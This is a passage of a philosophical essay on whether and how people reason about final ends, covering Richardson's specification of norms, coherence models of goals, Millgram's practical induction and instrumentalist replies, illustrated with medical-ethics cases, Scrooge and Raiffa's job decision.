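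Cammack's first objection is that the reading destroys the distinction Aristotle was drawing. If deliberating about what is toward the end includes deliberating about what counts as the end, "deliberating about the end" seems to have no meaning left, and it is hard to see why Aristotle denied so often that we do it. A defender of Wiggins can reply that whether to seek happiness and what happiness consists in are different questions, and that Aristotle could have put the first beyond deliberation while leaving room for deliberation about the second.

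Cammack's evidence from vocabulary is harder to explain away. When Aristotle describes his own inquiries into happiness, he uses verbs meaning to consider, examine, search for or define, but not the verb for deliberating. She knows of no Greek text with a phrase such as "let us deliberate about happiness".

She also offers an explanation, based on Aristotle's claim that people deliberate only about practical matters within their power, which is why nobody deliberates about solstices or how to spell a word. In her view, he thought our ends were outside our power too, because individuals do not choose them. They come from nature, which for human beings includes language and political life.

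Both sides cite the passage in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* where Aristotle says that excellence in deliberation is correctness about what conduces to the end "whereof practical wisdom is a true judgment". Wiggins quotes it to show that specifying the end belongs to practical wisdom, and Cammack lists it among the places where Aristotle repeats his denial that we deliberate about ends. "Whereof" can refer either to the end or to what conduces to it, and the choice between the two readings depends largely on which is meant.

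This dispute matters less than one might expect to whether people can reason from a vague end to a definite one. Cammack holds that Aristotle treated deliberation as only one kind of reasoning, and she allows that specifying an end could be another kind of rational activity. If she is right, Wiggins misread Aristotle but could still be right about practical reason. He could no longer cite Aristotle, though, to support the further idea that a person chooses a specification.

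### Richardson's four conditions

Neither Kolnai nor Wiggins left a test that one could apply to a proposed specification. Richardson supplied one in his 1990 article "Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems". By a norm he means a standard for action, such as a requirement, a prohibition or a permission, and he worded the test so that it also applies to ends. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, and Nordgren (2023), in *Pandemics and the precautionary principle*, both restate his conditions. Put together, they say that one norm specifies another if:

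1. The two are of the same normative type. A requirement can specify a requirement, but a permission can't.
2. Every instance of the new norm's "absolute counterpart" is also an instance of the old norm's absolute counterpart. The absolute counterpart of a norm is the same norm with "generally" changed to "always".
3. The new norm adds something of substance to the old one. It has clauses about what, where, when, why, how, by what means, by whom or to whom, and does more than change the logical form, for instance from "all" to "some".
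4. Each added clause is relevant to the old norm.

The couple's end was a comfortable house. Suppose that after seeing the sketches they want one with a separate kitchen and bedrooms that stay warm in January. The new end passes the test. It is still an end, and every house that fits it is also a comfortable house. The added clauses describe what the house should be like, and both are relevant to comfort.

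It would not pass if the couple had come to want a house that would sell at a profit. A draughty house in a fashionable street might sell well, so they could achieve the new end without achieving the old one. They may have good reasons for replacing their end, but an architect who made the same change on their behalf could not claim to be filling in the details of her brief. The fourth condition excludes details that are irrelevant to the original end, as when the couple decide they want a comfortable house with an even street number. Any such house would be comfortable, but the number has nothing to do with comfort.

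The successful example meets the second condition automatically, because it still contains the word "comfortable". But the architect can't build from that word, just as Matra's suppliers couldn't have built from "no connections". Somebody eventually has to replace it with a description of room sizes, temperatures and doors, and a house that fits that description might not be comfortable for the couple. So as a specification becomes easier to act on, people have more reason to check that it still satisfies the end they started from.

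Furlan gives an example from medical ethics, the norm that doctors should respect their patients' autonomy. A more specific version is that doctors should respect the autonomy of competent patients by following their advance directives when they become incompetent. An advance directive is a patient's instruction about her treatment for a time when she can no longer decide. Both norms are requirements, but the second specifies whose autonomy the doctor must respect, how and when. All these additions bear on autonomy.

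It is less obvious whether the second condition holds. A woman who wrote a directive refusing antibiotics might later have dementia, seem content and catch pneumonia. Some people would say that following the directive respects her autonomy, and others that it enforces the wishes of someone she no longer is. Logic alone can't settle whether the condition holds here, because that depends on a moral judgement about what respecting her would be.

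### Norms that hold only for the most part

Richardson's definition refers to absolute counterparts because he thinks most norms are not absolute. "Doctors should tell patients the truth" normally means that they generally should. In *Specifying ends*, a chapter of his book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, Richardson (1994) likewise says that the ends people start with need not apply to every possible act.

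His own example shows what this allows. *Combining value of information analysis and ethical argumentation in decisions on participation* (van der Wilt, Grutters and colleagues, 2018) gives a shortened version. A child is born with severe malformations, and the parents sincerely want the doctors to withhold food and water and let the child die. Three norms bear on the case. It is generally wrong to kill innocent persons, one should generally respect parents' reasonable choices about their children, and one should generally act in the best interest of people in one's care. As stated, these norms seem to conflict.

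The people deliberating may notice that the first norm is a more definite version of a broader one, that persons deserve respect. They ask why persons deserve it. If they answer that persons are self-conscious, they may specify the first norm to make it generally wrong to kill innocent people who have attained self-consciousness or could develop it. If the medical evidence shows that this child will almost certainly never develop self-consciousness, the norm no longer forbids them to do what the parents ask. If the child has some prospect of self-conscious life, they may instead narrow the second norm, so that they respect parents' choices only as long as those choices respect the child's rights.

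Many readers will reject the first of these specifications, and the definition does not oblige them to accept it, but the example's structure is useful. If the first norm had been absolute, anyone who accepted the exception would have had to give up the norm. Because the norm includes the word "generally", it already allowed for exceptions without listing them. The deliberators have now described one, and they can still truthfully say that killing innocent people is generally wrong.

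The example also shows that the second condition is ambiguous. Suppose that an "instance" of a norm is any act that complies with it, and that withholding food counts as killing. Letting the child die then complies with the absolute version of the narrower norm but violates the absolute version of the original, so the condition fails. It holds only if an instance is a case to which the norm applies. The condition is then met because the wider norm also protects everyone whom the narrower one protects.

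Clauses can therefore narrow a norm in two ways. The clause "by following their advance directives" restricts what counts as complying, so the doctor has fewer options than before. He gains options when "who have attained self-consciousness" is added, because the norm then covers fewer cases. A delegate who specifies her instructions by reducing the cases they cover releases herself from part of them, so her principal has a particular interest in knowing about it.

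Furlan objects that Richardson wants a specified norm to do two incompatible things. It is supposed to preserve the original norm, because whatever satisfies the new one satisfies the old, but also to change the original's content, since otherwise it could not remove a conflict. Furlan cannot imagine a convincing way to have both.

A clause that narrows what counts as complying does seem able to change a norm's content while still keeping to the original norm. Suppose two friends agree to meet in the afternoon and later settle on three o'clock. Arriving at three keeps the first agreement, but the content has changed, because arriving at four would have kept the first agreement and would break the second. The objection is stronger for clauses that narrow the range of cases. A norm can still hold generally with one exception, and perhaps with ten. But Richardson's conditions compare one norm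 with another and don't limit how many restrictions people may add in sequence. At some point the norm would no longer hold generally, even though each step had passed the test. Van der Wilt and colleagues also require the specified version to keep the normative force of the original, and they leave it to the people involved to judge whether it does.

### Why not deduce the answer?

The most familiar way to apply a norm is deduction. For example, everyone who makes a promise must keep it, and I made this promise, so I must keep it. The argument needs a first premise that has no exceptions and whose terms are clear enough to show whether the case falls under them. Richardson thinks practical reasoning can rarely start from such premises, and he calls the hope of reconstructing it as deduction "a chimerical distraction".

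Nordgren describes a public example from the Swedish Corona Commission, which examined the country's response to COVID-19. The commission proposed that Sweden adopt a precautionary principle for future crises. Under this principle, decision-makers who face a threat with very incomplete information should act against it rather than wait to understand it better. The commission thought that Sweden should have temporarily closed indoor venues such as restaurants and shopping centres, and temporarily banned entry to the country. It did not recommend lockdowns, which many other governments imposed on precautionary grounds.

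Nobody could have deduced either policy from the precautionary principle. Nordgren points out that the principle is ambiguous, because it could concern several types of threat and action, and vague, because it doesn't specify how much danger warrants action or how intrusive the action may be. The commission settled some of these questions with reasons of its own. It said that many countries with lockdowns had fared much worse than Sweden, that lockdowns restricted citizens' freedom unjustifiably, and that they did not seem sustainable. The appeal to freedom has nothing to do with precaution. People specify a norm partly by consulting other norms they hold, which a deduction from the precautionary principle alone would not have allowed.

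Deduction may still come in at the end, after the difficult work of specifying norms is done. Richardson claims that once people have specified their norms adequately for a given context, it will be obvious enough what they ought to do. Furlan counters with an argument by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that rules written in ordinary language always have an "open texture" and need judgement to apply. On this view, people who want rules explicit enough to apply without judgement misunderstand what rules can do. Hart's argument would be decisive against someone who hoped to finish specifying a norm for all cases, but Richardson can accept most of it because he limits his claim to a given context and treats every specification as open to revision.

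### Why not weigh one value against the other?

When two norms conflict, people often speak of weighing them. The British philosopher W. D. Ross held that each of several basic duties always counts for or against an action, and that when duties conflict, one has to judge which is weightier in that case. Suppose a patient refuses a treatment that would help him. Respect for his choice counts against treating him and concern for his welfare counts in favor, so the doctor has to judge which is weightier.

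Richardson objects that this judgement is arbitrary. The doctor may feel sure of it, but he has no grounds he could offer someone who weighs the two norms differently. Under specification, he would reexamine the norms themselves. Perhaps he should respect the refusals of patients who are competent to decide, and perhaps he should press a treatment on someone only when the benefit is both large and nearly certain. With clauses like these added, the two norms may be compatible.

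Van der Wilt and colleagues tried this on a real case, asking whether trials of drugs that prevent blood clots should have included women who had not reached the menopause. Patients take these drugs for atrial fibrillation, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The main trials of four newer drugs enrolled patients with an average age of about 70, most of them men. There was no trial evidence for premenopausal women, although doctors were prescribing them the drugs and there were signs that these women bled more while taking them. Under one norm, taking part in a trial should generally do participants more good than harm, which was doubtful for these women. Under another, doctors should generally not give patients treatments without sufficient evidence that they are safe and effective. Keeping the women out of the trials would satisfy the first norm but prevent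 researchers from collecting the evidence that the second requires.

Van der Wilt and colleagues propose narrowing the first norm so that it applies only to participants who are not altruistically motivated. A woman who understood the risk and wanted to help future patients could then take part. This proposal is better than a bare verdict that knowledge outweighs protection here, because it gives a reason that others can examine and apply to the next trial. But the exception looks too broad when applied to other trials. Researchers can find altruistic volunteers for very dangerous trials, and the narrower norm would not protect any of them.

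Critics also suspect that specification covertly relies on weighing. In the trial case, somebody had to decide which norm should give way. Furlan argues that such a decision needs a prior view about which norm has priority, and that supporters of specification have not yet fully answered this objection. The suspicion seems partly right, because the people who exempted altruists must have thought that a woman's free choice mattered more than protecting her from the risk.

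Weighing and specifying commit people to different things. A doctor who only weighs principles can favour the patient's choice today and his welfare tomorrow, and say that the weights were different. If she has written a clause about competence into a principle, she has to apply it tomorrow as well or openly revise it. A person who weighs can also bind herself by stating a general rule about what outweighs what, but she is then close to specifying. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook on medical ethics made specification widely known, specify their principles to avoid most conflicts and weigh them when a conflict remains.

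### Final ends

The norms considered so far have mostly been moral ones, which people share and can discuss. In his 1994 book, Richardson extended specification to the ends that a person seeks for their own sake. He expected that a critic might concede that people deliberate about these ends but deny that they can do so rationally. Richardson admits that he would then have won only a verbal victory.

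Richardson also can't answer Hume by asserting that some ends are rational whatever anyone wants. He accepts a form of internalism about reasons, roughly the view that something gives a person a reason to act only if it connects with what can move her. Specification suits this view because it starts from what people already want. The couple already want comfort, so when they conclude that for them it includes a separate kitchen, they need no further desire to make them want the kitchen. A Humean will say that the old desire then supplies all the motivation, and that the reasoning is only a search for ways to satisfy it.

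Garver's review of Richardson's book *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, published under the same title, lists the obstacles that Richardson tries to remove. One is the belief that people deliberate from ends and so cannot deliberate about them. Garver illustrates the reply with two people who change their ends while deciding what to do. One first wants national security and comes to want to do courageous deeds for their own sake. The other wants to be a doctor, learns what becoming and being one involve, and finds law school more and more attractive. Garver describes the first as specifying an end and the second as dropping one.

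He is clearly right about the second. The first is doubtful by Richardson's own conditions. Courage may be the part of national security that a single soldier can contribute, but a soldier can fight courageously in a battle that leaves the country no safer. People can evidently revise their ends sensibly in ways the 1990 definition does not cover.

Another obstacle is the view that one can choose rationally between different ends only by comparing them on a single scale. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held this view, and he looked for a few very general principles from which everything else would follow. Richardson replies that Sidgwick confused how general a judgement is with how much authority it has. People are often surest of concrete things. The couple are more certain that they could not live with an open kitchen than they are of any general account of comfort, and if an account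 implied that they would love one, they would do better to doubt the account. Reasoning can thus go from the particular judgement to the general end as well as the other way. Richardson still has to explain what makes one resulting set of ends better than another, and he looks for the answer in how well the ends in a set support one another.

The last obstacle is the regress argument, which left critics of instrumentalism to explain how one can reason about a final end without turning it into a means to something further. Specification allows this. Living with the separate kitchen is part of what being comfortable is for these two people, so the kitchen need not lead to some later state of comfort. Comfort remains their final end, and they have reasoned about it, though they have not shown that it is worth wanting.

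Garver is largely persuaded by Richardson, but he thinks Richardson is wrong to treat the obstacles as mere inventions of philosophers. He suggests that Sidgwick and John Stuart Mill kept ends out of rational deliberation for a practical reason, so that people would be free to live in different ways without having to defend their ends in public. If ends can be specified well or badly, someone else may claim to specify a person's ends better than that person can.

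## What makes one way of filling in an end better than another?

At the beginning of Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge lives to hoard money. By the end he enjoys spreading good cheer, and most readers think he has learned something about what to live for. Petersen (2020) uses Scrooge in *Machines learning values* to illustrate an old puzzle about how anyone could learn a final end. Petersen is mainly concerned with AI systems, but the puzzle applies to people too, and a specificationist has to answer it.

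### Scrooge's change of heart

What someone wants can change without any learning, as it would have if a blow to the head had made Scrooge generous. Petersen argues that learning involves correction, in which the learner compares how things are going with how they should be going and adjusts. So if Scrooge learned to prefer good cheer to money, he must have compared the two against some standard.

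If the standard was his own happiness, then happiness looks like his real final end, and money and good cheer were only two ways of getting it. But if he had no standard, he just stopped wanting one thing and started wanting another, and it is hard to see why the change was an improvement.

Petersen is content to say that Scrooge wanted happiness all along, as a vague end, and came to a better idea of what it consisted in. This is sensible, but the dilemma comes up again about happiness. If happiness is something definite, such as pleasant feeling, then Scrooge merely found out that good cheer causes more of it than money does, which an instrumentalist can easily explain. If happiness is still vague, it gives us no basis for choosing between a miser's idea of it and a generous man's. Someone would have to fill it in first, and we would still need to know how to tell a good way of filling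 it in from a bad one.

The dilemma contains the doubtful assumption that whatever someone uses as a standard must be what she is really after. A witness checks that the parts of her story fit together, but she isn't testifying in order to be consistent. Scrooge could likewise have had a standard for choosing between ends that was not one more thing he wanted, though someone still has to say what that standard was.

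### Harvard or Columbia

The same difficulty comes up in ordinary decisions. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, was teaching at Columbia University when Harvard offered him a job. According to a well-known anecdote, the philosopher Ernest Nagel found him fretting and suggested that he apply his own theories. "Come on, Ernest," Raiffa replied. "This is serious." But Raiffa later told an interviewer that he and his wife had scored and weighted ten objectives to make the decision.

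Petersen reduces the ten objectives to three and makes up the scores:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

If the Raiffas add up the scores, Columbia wins 20 to 19. If they count the objectives on which each university does better, Harvard wins two to one. They could also weight the objectives by importance. With weights of 5 for research, 3 for comfort and 2 for culture, Harvard gets 35 + 24 + 8 = 67 and Columbia gets 25 + 18 + 18 = 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Harvard gets 61 and Columbia gets 69.

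Harvard is two points ahead on research and two ahead on comfort, but five behind on culture. It therefore wins whenever culture has less than two sevenths of the total weight, or about 29%. How the Raiffas divide the rest between research and comfort makes no difference. They only have to decide whether culture matters that much to them, which they can't work out by arithmetic.

Petersen thinks it is too sceptical to conclude that the weights are arbitrary, since people fret over such choices precisely because they think one combination would be better for them and don't know which. Their fretting shows that they believe there is a better combination, but they could be mistaken.

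### Reasoning without an umpire

Suppose the Raiffas give culture a low weight, get Harvard as the answer and are dismayed. They might decide that they had underestimated how much their friends in New York matter to them, and raise the weight. Or they might realise that their dismay is only dread of packing, and leave the weight alone.

Richardson thinks that people deliberate well about ends when they adjust their ends, norms and particular judgments to one another, and none of these always overrides the others. Garver reports that Richardson contrasts this with a hierarchy of courts, in which each question can be appealed up to the highest court. In Richardson's account, no principle marks the point where deliberation has to stop. The person deliberating is "sovereign" and declares it closed.

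This avoids making the standard a further end, but the choice may seem arbitrary. If Scrooge can settle the matter whenever he likes, why shouldn't he settle it while he is still a miser? Richardson can answer that a judge whose rulings nobody can appeal may still rule well or badly, depending on her reasons. For him, the reasons are good if they lead to ends and norms that support one another.

The procedure is close to reflective equilibrium, in which people revise general principles and particular judgments until the two agree. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that this method needs a separate justification for each subject to which people apply it. It is well justified in grammar, because a language would not work as a tool for communication if its rules were badly at odds with what its speakers find acceptable. A linguist therefore has reason to treat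 speakers' judgments as evidence while still overruling a few. The method has no justification in fundamental physics, because the world need not match our intuitions.

Final ends seem to fall in between. The couple who want a comfortable house have some of the authority of native speakers, since a house they both hate living in is not comfortable for them, whatever the theory behind it. Scrooge's reactions are less trustworthy. At the start of the story he is sure that Christmas is humbug, and adjusting his other views to fit that judgment might only have made him a more consistent miser.

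### Coherence as a calculation

To know whether a set of ends has become more coherent, we need to know what coherence is. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, give an exact definition. Petersen compares the problem to seating guests at a wedding, where some pairs get on and others don't, and the host looks for the arrangement with the best total. For a set of ends, the procedure is:

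1. List the elements, which may be ends, actions or beliefs.
2. Put a positive constraint between two elements that support each other and a negative constraint between two that conflict. Give each constraint a weight.
3. Divide the elements into those to accept and those to reject.
4. Add up the weights of the constraints that this division satisfies. It satisfies a positive constraint if both elements are on the same side, and a negative one if they are on opposite sides.
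5. Choose the division with the highest total.

Suppose Scrooge is considering hoarding, giving, safety from poverty, and company. Hoarding and safety support each other with a weight of 2, and so do giving and company. Hoarding conflicts with giving, with a weight of 3. There are sixteen ways to divide four elements, including these:

| Accept | Reject | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hoarding, safety | Giving, company | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 |
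| Giving, company | Hoarding, safety | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 |
| Hoarding, safety, company | Giving | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| All four | None | 2 + 2 = 4 |

The miser and the reformed man tie for first place. The numbers are invented, but any numbers would give a tie of this sort. If someone accepts everything she had rejected and rejects everything she had accepted, which elements are on the same side as each other doesn't change, so the total doesn't either. The constraints between ends therefore never favour a set of ends over its exact opposite.

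In *Inference to the Best Plan*, Thagard and Millgram (1995) deal with this by giving some goals priority for "intrinsic or other non-coherence reasons", such as biological needs or indoctrination. In the table, we can treat a priority as extra weight for accepting an end. If company has a priority of 2 and safety a priority of 1, the reformed Scrooge wins by 9 to 8, but if we swap the priorities, the miser wins by the same score.

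Facts can also change the result. Suppose safety has the higher priority, but Scrooge realises that he has had enough money for years and that hoarding more no longer makes him safer. The constraint between hoarding and safety disappears. He can now accept giving, company and safety, reject hoarding, and satisfy every remaining constraint, for a total of 8. The miser's total falls to 7. In this version of the story, an instrumentalist seems right to say that Scrooge wanted safety and company all along and has just found a better way to get both.

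Thagard and Millgram wrote a program that works on the same principle and tried it on a version of Raiffa's dilemma. They gave "Howard" three goals with priorities of their own: scientific understanding, his family's happiness and his own happiness. The subgoals included comfort, prestige, salary and excitement. Since they knew little about the real man's goals, they gave nearly all the links the same strength. The program favoured moving and gave Howard's comfort a low final value, because comfort conflicted with excitement. When they gave his comfort and his family's comfort priorities of their own, the program favoured staying. So its result depended on the priorities they entered, just as the Raiffas' result depended on their weights.

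The program still does more than add up fixed scores, because it evaluates goals and actions together and can reject a goal that fits badly. Thagard and Millgram give the example of an academic who wants to teach well and do good research, but has too little time for both. She decides to write a book based on her course. This new goal supports the other two, so the whole set becomes more coherent. The program does not explain how she thought of the book, but it does show how she could have a reason to adopt that goal once she had thought of it.

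They also describe a circle in which someone wants to survive, so he wants food, so he wants a job, and he enjoys the job so much that he wants to survive in order to keep it. If he had to justify each end by a further one, he would only return to the end he started with. Thagard and Verbeurgt reply that circularity is a problem only for reasoning that proceeds in steps, whereas their procedure evaluates all the elements at once. This is a good reply to the assumption that justification has to be a chain, but it doesn't distinguish a miser's ends from a philanthropist's, since both sets can be mutually supporting.

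### How clear a standard is coherence?

Millgram himself was not satisfied with coherence as a standard. Petersen quotes his remark that "coherence is a vague concept; we should expect it to require specification." This is awkward for a specificationist, who would need some way to tell a good specification of coherence from a bad one. The legal scholar Pethick goes further, arguing that coherence only seems to come in degrees. If he is right, it makes no sense to choose the more coherent of two sets of ends.

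Thagard and Verbeurgt define coherence precisely, but their definition takes the list of constraints and their weights as given. In the Scrooge example, the weight of 3 for the conflict between hoarding and giving was chosen rather than discovered, and a different number might have been just as reasonable.

The calculation is also very hard. With a hundred elements, there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> possible divisions to compare, and Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that no efficient method can always find the best one, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. They describe a method that guarantees an expected total of at least 87.8% of the best possible one. But two sets of ends can have almost the same score and lead to completely different lives. When the reformed Scrooge beat the miser by 9 to 8, the miser had 89% of the best total, which is above the guaranteed level.

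For the same reason, a small change in circumstances can reverse the result. If safety has a priority of 1, the reformed Scrooge wins when company's priority is 1.1, and the miser wins when it is 0.9. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), a doctoral dissertation, makes this objection to coherence theories in general. People have to act over time, and someone who always switched to the most coherent set of ends might never finish anything. A theory of practical reason therefore also needs an account of when to keep the ends one has.

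### Seeing what matters

Wiggins put less trust in any procedure. He drew on Aristotle, who says in Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that reasoning alone can't easily settle how far a man may go wrong, for example in his anger, before he deserves blame. The answer depends on the particular facts, and "the decision rests with perception". Wiggins thought that specifying an end also takes this kind of perception, because the person deliberating has to notice which concerns are relevant to the situation. On his view, the wisest person is the one who brings the greatest number of relevant concerns to bear.

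This fits Dickens's story, in which the ghosts hardly argue with Scrooge. One of them takes him to his clerk's house, where Scrooge sees a sick child he had never thought about and asks whether the boy will live. He is now in a better position to judge, because he still knows what money is good for and also knows something he had overlooked. His change is therefore not arbitrary, even though noticing the child is not a further end that his generosity serves.

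It is hard to tell seeing what matters from merely seeming to see it. Gibbard (2007) reports a psychological theory on which people reach most moral judgments by quick emotional reactions, then argue for the conclusion they already hold, firmly convinced that their reasoning is sound. If this theory is right, confidence is poor evidence that someone has perceived anything. A person can still point out to others what she has noticed, as the ghost does, and they may come to see it too.

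But that won't help much if everyone has already noticed everything relevant. The Raiffas know about the research, the comfort and the culture. If one thinks culture deserves a third of the weight and the other a quarter, Wiggins can only advise them to look again. He might not have minded, since he doubted that any theory could spare people the work of judging.

### Learning by disappointment

After doing the calculations, the Raiffas committed themselves to the decision in every way except formally, then waited a week to see how they slept. Millgram thinks people can learn from experiences like this what is worth wanting. In *Practical Induction* (1997), he compares this with ordinary induction, in which someone who has seen many green lawns concludes that lawns are generally green.

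Buckareff's review of the book gives an example of practical induction. A man has drunk several pints of Guinness and judged each one worth drinking. He concludes that Guinness in general is worth drinking, and this conclusion can guide what he orders next. Like other inductive conclusions, it is open to correction by later experience.

The obvious objection is that the man already wanted something enjoyable and has only predicted that he will enjoy Guinness. Millgram grants that some cases are like this. But he argues that when people enter a new area of life, they often have no existing desire general enough to connect with what they learn there, so they have to find out from experience how the new things matter. Buckareff is not sure that this answers the objection. The beer and the Raiffas' week of sleep don't help Millgram much, since the man already liked beer and the Raiffas may just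 have wanted to avoid regret.

Millgram's own career is a better example. He went into philosophy thinking the point was to establish results that later philosophers could build on. He came to think there were no such results, because other people always took apart whatever was proposed. But he also found that trying to solve the problems, and taking apart other people's solutions, greatly improved his understanding, and that this made the work worthwhile. A critic can still say that Millgram had wanted understanding from the start. But if he had known he would establish nothing, he might reasonably have expected philosophy to be a waste of time.

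Millgram denies that pleasure, or any other single thing, is the final end that makes everything else worthwhile. An experience can be evidence without being a goal. A chemist checks her theory against a thermometer, but she does not do chemistry for the sake of thermometer readings. Similarly, Scrooge's pleasure in giving could show him that giving is worthwhile without being the reason he gives.

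Millgram's account also helps distinguish learning from sour grapes. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that he never wanted them. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", where someone changes a desire to fit the facts instead of misreading the facts to fit a desire. The fox is disappointed because he didn't get the grapes, whereas Millgram thinks people learn from being disappointed when they get what they wanted. To learn this way, the fox would have to taste the grapes first.

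People may have to give up a lot to find out that way. Millgram suggests that someone with a large ambition should try out the parts most likely to disappoint her before she pursues the whole. This is good advice when the parts can be tried separately, but nobody can try out a small part of having children. People also don't always learn from experience. Scrooge hoarded money for years, apparently without much joy, and reconsidered only after the ghosts visited him.

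Practical induction and coherence can also be combined. Thagard and Millgram's procedure needs an outside reason to favour some ends over others, and experience is a better source of such reasons than indoctrination. If Scrooge spends a day in good company and finds it worthwhile, he has grounds for giving company a higher priority, and can then work out how his other ends fit with it.

### A coherent Caligula

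The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who aims above all to make other people suffer. His beliefs are consistent, and his other ends support this aim. If coherence were enough to make a set of ends reasonable, his would be reasonable.

Many real cruel people may also want to be loved or to sleep soundly at night, and their cruelty gets in the way. Scrooge's reform, for example, depends on his having some remaining wish for company. But if the only thing wrong with cruelty is that it conflicts with a cruel man's other ends, he could solve the problem by giving up those ends.

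A specificationist can also reply that a standard for filling in ends isn't meant to tell us which ends are worth having. Caligula may have an excellent specification of a terrible end, just as an architect can draw excellent plans for a torture chamber. This reply answers the objection, but it also means that specification can't show that Scrooge was right to change unless he already had an end that the change served better.

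Carlsmith raises a similar worry about people who hold that the right values are the ones they would reach by reflection. If that is all that makes values right, reflection could end anywhere, even in a resolution to "maximize bricks!", and still be correct. Wiggins and Millgram are better placed to respond than someone who relies on coherence alone, because they think people can be wrong about what matters even when their views fit together. They could say that Caligula fails to see why suffering is bad, or that he has drawn the wrong lesson from it. But Caligula has seen a great deal of suffering and enjoyed it, so to say that he is wrong, they need a claim about suffering that does not depend on how he reacts to it.

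### Does specification hide the weighing?

Long before Furlan, critics in bioethics suspected that specification covertly relies on weighing. Carson Strong argued in 2000 that a doctor facing a detailed clinical case cannot determine which principle should give way just by specifying them. Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and K. Danner Clouser made the related complaint that no moral system connects the principles.

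The examples so far support the critics. The Raiffas had to weight culture, and Scrooge's ends needed priorities. In both cases, the procedure did not determine how important each consideration was, so somebody had to judge. The theory that people reason like lawyers makes this more worrying, because a doctor who has already made up her mind can write whatever clause gives her the answer she wants.

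If she keeps doing this, her norms may end up like the platform of a political party, a comparison Millgram uses to distinguish equilibrium from coherence. The party changes one policy to keep one faction from leaving and another to keep a second faction, until nobody leaves. The platform is then in equilibrium, but nobody would expect it to be coherent. A principle with a new exception for every hard case could be stable and incoherent in the same way.

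Still, a judgment that starts as an intuition can be examined. Once the doctor has written down her clause, other people can try it on cases she did not have in mind. Gert, Culver and Clouser proposed a test of this kind for exceptions to moral rules, which is to ask what would happen if everyone knew the exception was allowed. The exception for altruistic volunteers in drug trials would probably fail it. If everyone knew that researchers could expose such volunteers to any risk, people might well stop trusting medical trials. The researchers would have a reason to limit the exception to small risks, and would have to judge how small.

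## Is this only means–end reasoning under another name?

In almost every example so far, the people deliberating already wanted something. An instrumentalist may therefore suspect that the critics have described ordinary means–end reasoning in unusual detail and renamed it. This suspicion is hard to dismiss because the best defenders of the Humean view think deliberation includes much more than working out what would cause a desired result.

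### What a careful instrumentalist can allow

The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1980), starts from what he calls the "sub-Humean model", on which someone has a reason to do something if it would serve one of her desires. He thinks this is too simple, because a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink what is in the bottle, although he thinks he does.

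Williams also thinks the model leaves out most of what people do when they deliberate. They look for the most convenient or pleasant way to get something. They schedule their aims so that all of them fit. When two aims conflict, they consider which matters more to them, even if the aims don't supply different amounts of the same thing. They also find "constitutive solutions", as when people who want entertainment decide what would make an entertaining evening. Imagining something more concretely can also make them lose a desire for it or form a new one.

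Williams keeps one restriction, that deliberation must start from something the person already cares about, whether a desire, a loyalty or a project. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family of soldiers presses him to join the army, but he hates everything about military life. Williams thinks Owen has no reason to enlist, whatever his family says, if no sound deliberation could lead him from what he cares about to enlisting.

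A specificationist can accept nearly all of this. Richardson, too, thinks that reasons have to connect with what can move a person. Williams credits Kolnai with the point that discovering a causal means is not yet practical reasoning, and he says that we can define notions of rationality that are not purely means–end. So Williams's account is Humean but not instrumentalist in the narrow sense.

Fehige is closer to being one. He holds that to desire something is, roughly, to be disposed to feel pleased when picturing it fully. A desire counts if the person, when calm, sober and awake, would be happier picturing the thing than picturing its absence. On his view, the rational thing to do is whatever she believes would best fulfil the desires that pass this test.

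On this view, people can also criticise their desires. A smoker has reason to lose his desire for cigarettes, and a man whose love will never be returned has reason to get over it, because each would then have more of his desires fulfilled. Fehige knows of no other rational ground for changing a desire. He adds that people need not change their projects often, since each new project requires new skills, friends and tools. He calls the position "moderate instrumentalism", and he can use it to redescribe what the critics say about ends in several ways.

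### The kitchen as part of the comfort

Specification can be redescribed as means–end reasoning in which the end is fixed but vague, and the agent searches for constitutive means to it. On this view, the couple choose the separate kitchen for the sake of comfort, as they might choose a film for the sake of an entertaining evening.

This fits their sense that they are getting clearer about an old end. If "means" includes constitutive means, much of what Wiggins and Richardson describe is means–end reasoning, and arguing about the word would be pointless.

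But a vague end may have several constituents that exclude one another. Suppose a young woman wants a life useful to other people and could either become a surgeon or found a village school. Either life would be useful, and she can't lead both, so her end does not determine which she should choose.

Schmidtz discusses an easier case. Someone who wants exercise can run two miles or ride a stationary bicycle. He can ask which is easier on his knees, which takes less time, and whether the bicycle will disturb the neighbours. If the answers do not favour either option, the best he can do is pick one.

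An instrumentalist can say the same about the surgeon and the school. The young woman also cares about money, sleep and living near her parents, and these will usually decide the matter. If they don't, she can toss a coin without being irrational. This position is consistent and may be right, but it means reasoning can fail to settle the choices people find hardest. A critic who thinks more reasoning is possible in those cases has to say what it consists of, and neither coherence nor experience always provides an answer.

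This redescription has more trouble explaining what happens after the choice. Someone who picked a film only for entertainment should be willing to swap it for an equally entertaining concert. But a woman who has been a surgeon for ten years may refuse to leave surgery for work at a school that would do just as much good. Perhaps she is only thinking of her years of training. But she may also have come to want to be useful as a surgeon, which is a more definite final end than the one she started with. If so, the instrumentalist can explain how she acquired that end, but can't say that only her means have changed.

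### Finding out what one wanted all along

The instrumentalist can also say that the end was definite from the start and that deliberation only improved the person's beliefs about it. On this account, the couple always preferred a separate kitchen, and they learned this from the sketches.

Fehige applies this idea to one of Richardson's examples. A politician plans to impress voters by making a show of helping the homeless. As he thinks the plan over, he sees how appalling their situation is, and the idea of using them disgusts him. He ends up wanting to help them whether or not he wins the election. Richardson says deliberation has given him a new final end, while Fehige says he has discovered what his ends already were. They agree that he should now help.

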